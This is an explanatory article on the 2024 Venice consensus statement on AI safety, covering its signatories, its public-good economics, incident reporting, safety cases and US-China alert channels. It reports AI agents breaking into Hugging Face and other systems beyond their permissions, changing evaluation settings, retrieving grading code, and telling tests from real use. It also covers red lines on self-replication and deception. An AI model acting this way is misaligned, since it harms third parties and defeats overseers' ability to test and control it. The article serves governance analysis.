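# The 2024 Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

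## Who met in Venice, and what they meant by a global public good

The Venice statement, titled *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* and dated 8 September 2024, is a short text on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. About thirty scientists and policy figures from China, the West and Singapore signed it. They asked governments to cooperate on AI safety, which here means keeping very capable AI systems under human control and away from people who would use them to do great harm.

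Four researchers convened the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). In October 2023 they brought more than twenty scientists and governance experts to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Tsinghua AIR reports that some of those present signed a call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines", things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without human approval. The group has met twice since Venice, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026. Tsinghua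 IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings in total.

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the dialogues. At the time of the Venice meeting, it was a project of FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety. FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that SAIF had become an independent non-profit, with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board. SAIF takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

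### The meeting and the signatories

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted the Venice meeting in the Casa dei Tre Oci from 5 to 8 September 2024. The Beijing meeting had settled what AI systems must not do. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants now wanted ways to enforce those limits. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists session topics including early-warning thresholds (capability levels at which a model may be close to a red line), the AI Safety Institutes that several governments had recently founded, international governance, and verification (checking whether developers' and states' claims about AI systems are true).

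The scientists based their statement on these sessions. On the second day policymakers and other experts joined them, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards. The scientists presented the text to these guests and discussed with them how to get governments to act on it. The former diplomat Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Zeng Yi, who were among the best-known Chinese participants, took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian-based pioneer of neural networks, also took part remotely. The group published the statement on Monday 16 September.

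The number of signatories is slightly uncertain. IDAIS lists 33 Venice signatories on FAR.AI's website, but a March 2026 copy of its own site lists 31, omitting Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Zhang's absence is odd because he convened the meeting and his institute reported that he joined in the meeting's call, so one of the two sites may contain a mistake.

University researchers form the largest group on either list. They include Bengio, Yao, Hinton, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Several signatories work at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all of which the Chinese state supports. Besides Robinson and Fu, the former officials include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, once a justice of California's Supreme Court and now president of the Carnegie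 Endowment for International Peace. Few signatories work at companies that build large models. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta did. Singapore sent Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at its media and technology regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads its AI Safety Institute.

None of these signatures bound a government. Siddiqui et al. (2025) class IDAIS as a track-two dialogue, the diplomatic term for a meeting of people who do not represent their governments, held to prepare or inform official talks. The presence of the Singaporeans makes that label slightly less clear. The Center for Data Innovation's *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (2024) uses "track two" only for meetings of unofficial participants, and "track 1.5" for meetings that mix them with officials.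 But no one in Venice had authority to commit the government of Singapore, the United States or China.

### The argument and the three proposals

The signatories write that experts agree AI systems that match or surpass human intelligence are likely within decades, and that many expect them imminently. (The claim is slightly weaker in the official Chinese translation, where experts "generally" agree.) They warn that losing control of such systems, or using them maliciously, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to control them does not exist yet. Because the danger would reach every country, they conclude that states must recognise AI safety as a global public good and govern the risks together.

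The signatories then argue that this is politically possible. Despite geopolitical tensions, states and developers had already committed to common principles at two intergovernmental summits, and governments had founded AI Safety Institutes as a result. The signatories want these efforts to continue and expand to include national authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents, a shared contingency plan, and eventually an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. Researchers cannot wait for these measures, because they have to develop and test the missing safety methods before dangerous systems arrive. The signatories therefore ask states to "carve out AI safety" as a field of academic and technical cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

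The programme has three parts:

- **Emergency preparedness agreements and institutions**, through which national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents and agree in advance how to respond.
- **A safety assurance framework**, under which developers would have to make a high-confidence case that a model is safe before deploying it, if its capabilities exceed set thresholds.
- **Independent global research on safety and verification**, paid for by many governments and philanthropists, to let states check the claims of developers and perhaps of other states.

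### What makes a good public, and why countries underpay for it

The phrase "global public good" appears only once in the statement outside the title, and it is not defined. Economists use it for something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can benefit from without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, classifies several examples by these two properties. Anyone can fish in the ocean, but each catch leaves fewer fish for other crews. A satellite network lacks the other property, because its operator can exclude people even though serving one more user takes nothing from the rest. A stable climate has both properties, and so would a low risk of AI catastrophe.

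Every country wants goods of this kind, but each would rather others paid for them. Suppose that ten countries can each adopt a safety measure, such as a programme for testing models before release. Each adoption costs the adopting country 5 and, by making a disaster less likely, gives all ten countries a benefit of 2 each, or 20 in total. A country that acts alone loses 3, so it does not act. If all ten adopted the measure, each would receive 20, pay 5 and come out 15 ahead. But a country that then dropped out would still receive 18 from the other nine and pay nothing, leaving it 3 better off than if it had stayed in. Each country saves 3 by not adopting the measure, whatever the others do, and if they all reason this way, they all end up with zero instead of 15. The same problem arises whenever the measure costs more than the benefit to the country adopting it but less than the total benefit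 to all countries, which here means any cost between 2 and 20.

There are two ways to solve this problem. Countries can agree that each will adopt the measure as long as the others do, which works only if they can check whether the others are complying. Or one country may care enough to adopt it regardless. If that country's own benefit were 6, it would act without any treaty, and the other nine would benefit too. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might provide some AI safety in this way, by enforcing standards at home for their own reasons. They add that powers acting separately may also push each other to race faster, and lose part of what they had gained.

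In the example the benefits add up, so nine careful countries get nine tenths of the protection. For some safety measures, though, protection depends mostly on the least careful country. Suppose all ten countries host companies whose models could help someone build a biological weapon, and nine governments make those companies guard their models closely. If a developer in the tenth country lets its model leak, anyone can copy it and run it anywhere, so the other nine countries' precautions achieve very little. If each country's carefulness is scored from 0 to 10, and nine countries score 9 while one scores 2, the world's protection is about 2. A careful country adds nothing to that by raising its own score to 10, but it can double the protection of all ten countries, including itself, by helping the least careful one reach 4.

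Economists call this a weakest-link good. Blomquist and colleagues compare it to infectious disease surveillance, and infer that every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI needs at least basic monitoring. They contrast it with a "best-shot" good, where a single success serves everyone, such as a breakthrough in proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. The Venice programme contains both kinds. A few rich states could pay for most of the research and share the results, but if one country lacks a national authority, the others cannot fill the gap from outside.

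### Where the label fits and where it fails

The Oxford Martin paper is sympathetic to the term "global public good", and one of its authors, Robert Trager, also signed the Venice statement. Blomquist and colleagues find that the term fits the knowledge that safety research produces, because testing protocols, evaluation tools and incident-handling procedures remain just as useful when another country copies them. They find that it also fits the incentives of companies, which pay for safety measures themselves and cannot charge the rest of the world for the protection.

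The term "global public good" fits the inputs to safety research less well. Computing power, research money and trained people are scarce, and those who have them can withhold them. Companies may also invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives a state a reason to keep it from its rivals.

Blomquist and colleagues worry more about accountability. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced systems, and there is a clear moral case that they should make them safe. Calling safety a global public good can make it everyone's responsibility and weaken the obligation on those few. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it applies less to the Venice proposals, which put the burden of proof on developers and list the duties of states.

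The Venice statement is more open to criticism on equity. Poorer countries may see safety rules as a barrier to their development, as they once saw limits on carbon emissions. Climate negotiators responded to that concern with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", but the Venice signatories offer nothing comparable. They suggest making market access conditional on compliance with global standards, a penalty that would fall hardest on countries with little say in writing them. No signatory is listed with an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

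Blomquist and colleagues seem to read too much into the statement when they take the signatories to mean that safety protocols and verification methods are themselves the public good. The signatories apply the phrase to AI safety as a whole, and the protocols are means to it. A state can keep a testing method secret, but the free-rider problem arises because it cannot stop its neighbours from benefiting when disasters are avoided.

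### Reception and objections

The New York Times reported on the statement the day it was released, in an article that Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted. Hadfield's comment to the newspaper best explains the emergency proposal. Nobody had a plan for what to do if models were found to be improving themselves, and she asked, if we detect that six months from now, "who are you going to call?" The article also reported the group's concern that governments need a way to warn each other about risks without making companies reveal trade secrets to competitors, and it described the meetings as a rare venue for Chinese and Western scientists in a tense period.

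In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema*, Gardels compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought some thirty scientists from East and West together in Nova Scotia in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among others, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He hopes "disinterested scientists" who know AI from the inside will have a similar influence. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, so his praise is not independent. "Disinterested" is also a generous description of a group that includes the chief scientist of Zhipu AI and an employee of Anthropic.

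A harder objection is that the signatories were self-selected. SAIF decided whom to invite, and researchers who think talk of catastrophe is overblown had little reason to come. Of the 31 people on the shorter list, four work for SAIF, one heads FAR.AI and one is president of the host institute. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* makes the complaint more generally, arguing that a well-funded and well-connected community increasingly sets the terms of public debate. The Inquirer's opinion column *AI’s greatest risk* goes further, arguing that getting one's own definition of risk accepted as "scientific consensus" is a form of power, and that the public-good slogan is a Chinese narrative that challenges Western dominance.

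The charge about China is the weaker of these. A Chinese working report with almost the same title came out in Shanghai two months before Venice. But Bengio, Russell and other Western scientists had already endorsed a similar idea at Ditchley Park in 2023, in a statement whose Chinese version describes AI safety as a common interest of the whole world. The Venice proposals would also require Chinese developers to open their records to outside auditors, which would be an unlikely demand if the aim were a propaganda victory. Self-selection seriously weakens the claim of "consensus" and the sentence about what experts agree on, for which the signatories cite no survey. It matters less for the proposals, because the merits of a scheme for registering models don't depend on who thought of it.

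The signatories ask a great deal of states but have no mandate to deliver any of it. Defenders of track-two talks concede this but see it as an advantage. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a former official, says "We are not the government" and explains that unofficial participants can look for overlap between two countries' policies while both governments keep the right to deny everything. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) adds that the think tank's own dialogue with Tsinghua has taken up questions before either government had fully formed a position. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes routes to influence that include training experts who later enter government and maintaining contacts in case the political climate changes. These mechanisms are plausible but slow. The evidence for IDAIS itself is a remark in FAR.AI's announcement by Ya-Qin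 Zhang, one of the conveners. He said that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy, but he did not name a specific policy.

Three months before Venice, the Center for Data Innovation complained that most participants in track-two talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, and that too few knew the technology. Venice had the opposite mix, and a 2026 poll suggests a possible drawback. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics for an official US-China dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic, while the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: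 nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. Neither is among the three Venice proposals. A poll of thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and referrals is weak evidence, but the former officials' doubts deserve some weight because all seven had dealt directly with Chinese negotiators.

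## Emergency preparedness: national authorities, incident reports and an international body

The first Venice proposal covers what governments should do when something goes wrong with an advanced AI system. The signatories want states to agree on this "regardless of their development timescale", without first having to settle how soon dangerous systems will arrive. They don't put the parts of the proposal in order, but the parts form a sequence. A developer would tell its own government what it has built and, later, what has gone wrong. That government would tell others, and they would all respond in ways they had already agreed.

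### How the scheme would operate

Each state would first set up a national authority. Developers would then register their models with it and disclose information about them. The signatories do not say when developers would have to register a model. If they do so only on release, the authority knows nothing about systems that a company trains and uses internally. If they register before training, they have to guess what the model will be able to do.

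Developers would also report incidents. IDAIS does not define "incident", which could cover anything from a chatbot's dangerous advice to the theft of a model. It also gives no rule for deciding which reports an authority should pass on to other countries.

The next item is tripwires, which are conditions agreed in advance that trigger a set response. The signatories use the word twice without explaining it. A tripwire might be a test result, such as a model proving able to copy itself to another computer unaided. It would then closely resemble the early-warning thresholds in the second proposal, and there would be some time to think. It might instead be an event, such as an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) reaching a computer outside its test environment. The response would then have to come within minutes or hours, and somebody would need the authority to order it without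 a meeting.

The national authorities would jointly write a global contingency plan for the worst cases. The signatories don't describe its contents, but it would presumably specify who calls whom and who can order a system shut down.

An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories leave incident reporting and contingency plans to "experts and safety authorities". This may be loose drafting, but taken literally it would give the body the least influence over the measures that most need to work across borders.

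Over time, the body could also set standards for verifying that states keep their commitments, and members could penalise states that break them by restricting access to their own markets. Such a penalty would hurt a company that sells its models abroad, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download for free, and a country with a very large home market could ignore it for a long time. The signatories do not say who would decide on a penalty or whether the accused state could veto it. They also do not say which states must join before the scheme takes effect, which is a serious gap because everyone's safety depends on the least careful state.

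AI authorities could define an incident with a test like the one in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. Officials assess whether the impact of a disease outbreak is serious, whether the outbreak is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If it meets any two of these criteria, the state must notify the organisation within 24 hours of making the assessment. A government that reports honestly may bring restrictions on itself, so it has a reason to delay, and an AI scheme would have the same weakness.

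### An illustration: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

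No government was operating the Venice scheme in July 2026, so this example is hypothetical. If the United States had had an AI safety authority whose rules covered models under test as well as models on sale, OpenAI would have registered the model behind the agents and disclosed its evaluation plans. The message board could have been the first tripwire. If OpenAI had agreed to stop any test in which isolated agents began to communicate, and had noticed the board in time, the attack might never have happened. The second tripwire would have been the agents' first entry into another company's computers, at which point OpenAI would have halted them and reported to the authority.

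Other governments would have heard only after the American authority had judged the incident serious enough to pass on. By then the break-in would have been under way or finished, so a foreign authority could not have prevented it. It could still have limited the damage by telling companies and agencies that use Hugging Face to check the files they had downloaded and replace their access keys, and by searching its own networks for traces of the agents. It would also have known that any strange traffic it found came from an accident at a private company and not from an American intelligence operation. Between rivals, that may be the most valuable part of the message, if the recipient believes it.

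Two other incidents from the same summer show why the reporting threshold matters. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. If authorities shared only incidents that harmed another country, they would not have shared this one, although developers elsewhere could have learned from it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics a month earlier, also during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records of individual patients, so a threshold based on damage might have excluded the case.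 Yet few governments would accept not being told about a foreign company's AI inside their own systems.

### Reporting laws and international forums

Some developers already have a legal duty to report incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a public safety authority within 24 hours.

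The definition in SB 53 is narrow. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over it, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at a software platform injures nobody directly, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have to fit that category, and a lawyer could dispute each of its conditions.

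New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten or fifteen for other kinds of harm. The five-day category fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything in California's definition. The AI Office acts for 27 countries, which makes it the nearest existing equivalent of the reporting half of the Venice scheme.

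None of these laws provides for warnings between rival powers. California's officials may forward a report to the federal government, but they are not required to notify a foreign government.

The institutions that might carry such warnings currently do other work. In November 2024, two months after the Venice statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As the new name suggests, its members compare methods of testing models rather than run an emergency service. China was not a founding member, so the network began without one of the two countries whose developers matter most.

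The United Nations General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with a first session in Geneva in July 2026 and another planned for New York in 2027. Every member state, including China, can attend, which resolves the question of who must join. But the dialogue is a forum for discussion, with no register of models and no power to penalise anyone.

China has also been building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which is likely to be based in Shanghai. At the Shanghai AI conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These efforts could give poorer countries a voice that the Venice signatories did not offer them, but they could also divide the world into two groups of countries that each receive incident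 reports only from their own members.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest match to the cross-border step is the official AI dialogue that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two leaders agreed to launch a new round of AI safety talks, but Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that they discussed the idea without formalising it. Both accounts may be right if the leaders agreed in principle and left the details open. By July officials were planning a meeting for September, which the Washington Examiner (2026) described in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* as the first such dialogue under Trump.

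That meeting took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). He presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Stanciuc adds that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had pressed for years to reopen them. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed only that the countries had held their first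 AI dialogue during the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

The agreement came during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. It is seventh of the eight items in China's official list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under the three-sentence item, the two sides would establish a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

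The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American terms. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that they match China's except in vocabulary. The White House calls the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the channel one for "SI incidents". The difference is probably cosmetic, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But in an alert system without a written threshold, even a difference in name could lead to disputes over what each side promised to report.

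The channel resembles the incident reporting that the Venice signatories had asked for two years earlier, but that is not evidence that they influenced it. The US Treasury proposed the channel during tariff negotiations, two months after the Hugging Face attack, which is reason enough for a government to want an alert system.

It is also much smaller than the Venice scheme. Two countries can now warn each other, or soon will be able to, but they have not agreed on a register, tripwires or a shared plan. On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that China regards the United Nations as the main channel. He also said China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

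In mid-November EconoTimes could find no public statement from either government on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. In a speech on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing models before release and keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary mentions neither subject.

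It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks. Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced one result the next day, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses a grander phrase, perhaps for the same agreement. None of these reports mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel. The leaders may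 have treated their own conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would either side use it?

The main objection to the channel is that earlier direct lines between the United States and China have not always worked when they were needed. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A government that suspects an attack may prefer to stay silent while it decides what to do, or may show its anger by refusing a call. An AI incident could easily produce the same reaction, because AI agents breaking into a network look much like a state's hackers.

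The best reply comes from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, who told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires the two sides only to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same dangers, not to trust each other first. He argues that with named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, they could establish facts and intentions before either side miscalculates.

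This argument is more persuasive about receiving warnings than about sending them. Any government would like to know that a swarm of agents is loose, but one that reports an incident admits that one of its leading companies lost control of a system, and may reveal what that system can do. It has good reason to report anyway when the agents are already in the other country's networks and silence might look like guilt. When the company has contained the problem at home, the government gains little by reporting it. A channel that rests on shared vulnerability alone would therefore probably carry news of accidents that have crossed a border, but not of the near misses that come before them. The reporting duties agreed by the Venice signatories are meant to cover these near misses, but they depend on definitions that the signatories left out.

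Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert might even make matters worse if the recipient takes it for a cover story.

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the channel is easily achievable but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively. He also points out to Lim and Kok that it doesn't include companies, which are usually the first to know about an incident. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own evaluation, so US officials could not have warned China about them until someone told the US government. Under California's ordinary reporting deadline, that could take 15 days.

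## Safety assurance: what developers would have to show

The second Venice proposal, which the signatories call a Safety Assurance Framework, would apply before something goes wrong, whereas an alert channel helps only afterward. Before releasing a very capable model, and perhaps before finishing its training, a developer would have to show its own government that the model will not do certain things. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which critics have to show that a model is dangerous.

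### Red lines and early-warning thresholds

The list of forbidden things comes from the Beijing meeting of March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, and the participants expected to add more:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
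- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

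The ban on deception protects the other four red lines, since nobody can check whether a model respects them if it hides what it can do. Words like "unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, and the Venice signatories concede that scientists still have to agree on the risks and the red lines. The list also mixes abilities with actions. A model crosses the cyberattack line if it could carry out a serious attack, even if it never does, but it crosses the power-seeking line only by acting.

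Regulators need to act before a model crosses a red line, so the signatories want early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that show a model may cross a line or come close to it. For cyberattacks, the threshold might be the ability to break into a small, weakly defended test network, which is much easier than breaking into a large company. Models below the thresholds would need limited testing, and only those above would need a safety case, so most developers would never have to write one.

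The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a scheme of this kind in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), it sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception. Researchers then checked 18 leading models against them. Two of the laboratory's scientists had signed the Venice statement, which may have influenced the scheme. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, so the laboratory's ideas may equally have influenced the statement.

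### Approval, audits and monitoring

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The developer usually writes it, an independent third party reviews it, and a regulator or company board bases a decision on it. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long worked this way. The Venice signatories go beyond this definition by asking for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. For sufficiently advanced systems, they also want the case to cover the company itself, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. Incentives matter because a sound design gives less assurance if managers earn bonuses for shipping on time regardless of what engineers report.

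The Venice statement recommends audits more strongly than expert approval. States "should" make developers test regularly for dangerous capabilities, and independent auditors should check the results before release, with enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims. But states only "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. Such a requirement would go further than an audit, because it would let people outside the company stop a project rather than just tell a government that the developer's claims are false.

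The signatories are also inconsistent about timing. Their short summary of the proposal requires a safety case before deployment, and only the longer version mentions training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release might not have covered them.

Checks would continue after release, because models will interact with users and other models in ways that nobody can fully predict. The signatories suggest continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour and reports on where operators of critical systems have installed AI. They also want run-time checks, which test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold. For example, the case for a customer-service agent might assume that it cannot reach the company's payment system. If an administrator later connects the two, the check should detect the change and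 shut the agent down safely. None of these measures works well for a model that anyone can download, since a user can delete the check.

AI agents already do things that such checks are meant to catch. According to Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in controlled cyber evaluations. The tests caused no known harm.

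The signatories accept that each country may write its own framework, but they want states to recognise one another's. A developer could then prepare one safety case for several markets. This requires regulators to trust foreign auditors, which is easier between Britain and Japan than between the United States and China. Still, an action plan released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025 proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing. Concordia AI cautions that the plan was released under the conference's name, and that no government body had publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

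Finally, the signatories suggest giving AI engineers a professional duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. This could give an engineer grounds to refuse an order, but someone would first have to create a body that can discipline engineers.

### Why passing tests is not enough

The signatories think testing can reveal dangers but gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a regulator asks a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that a certain failure happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of passing one test would be 0.99999, and the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row would be 0.99999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The developer needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

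0.99999^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000.

All 300,000 tests must pass. If one fails, the developer needs about 474,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is not very safe for a popular product, because a service used a billion times a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times daily. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

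Running 300,000 tests is feasible, since a thousand copies of an agent, each working on hour-long tasks, would finish them in under two weeks. It is harder to make the tests independent and to match the conditions of real use. If a developer takes a hundred prompts and rewords each one 3,000 times, the results may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests would. Prompts picked at random also don't match how a criminal would use the system, because a criminal keeps trying prompts until one works.

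If a model behaves differently under test, its test results don't show how it will behave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 uses it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises all 300,000 tests, it passes them all, and the developer reports a failure rate at least a hundred times too low. If it recognises 99% of them, 3,000 tests still look real to it, and the developer should expect about three failures. At 99.9%, only 300 look real, and the developer has roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no failures. Only the tests that the model mistakes for real use provide evidence of how often it would fail there, and the developer may not know which tests those are.

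The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than thirty countries, has now found that models are learning to tell safety evaluations from deployment. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists this among the report's critical findings because it makes the evaluations less reliable.

### Can anyone write the safety case?

The main objection to the proposal is that nobody can yet write a quantitative, high-confidence safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Reactor designers know what each pipe is for and roughly how often such pipes crack, but AI developers train models without choosing their inner workings and have no comparable failure rates. The Venice signatories partly concede this, writing that the science needed to control very advanced systems does not exist yet.

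Some researchers think developers can make a useful start anyway. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) sets out a method for systems of any capability, from narrow tools to those built on frontier models. The method covers the whole system, including the people and organisations around it, and adjusts the effort to the risk. This helps because a developer can sometimes justify a narrow use of a model it does not fully understand.

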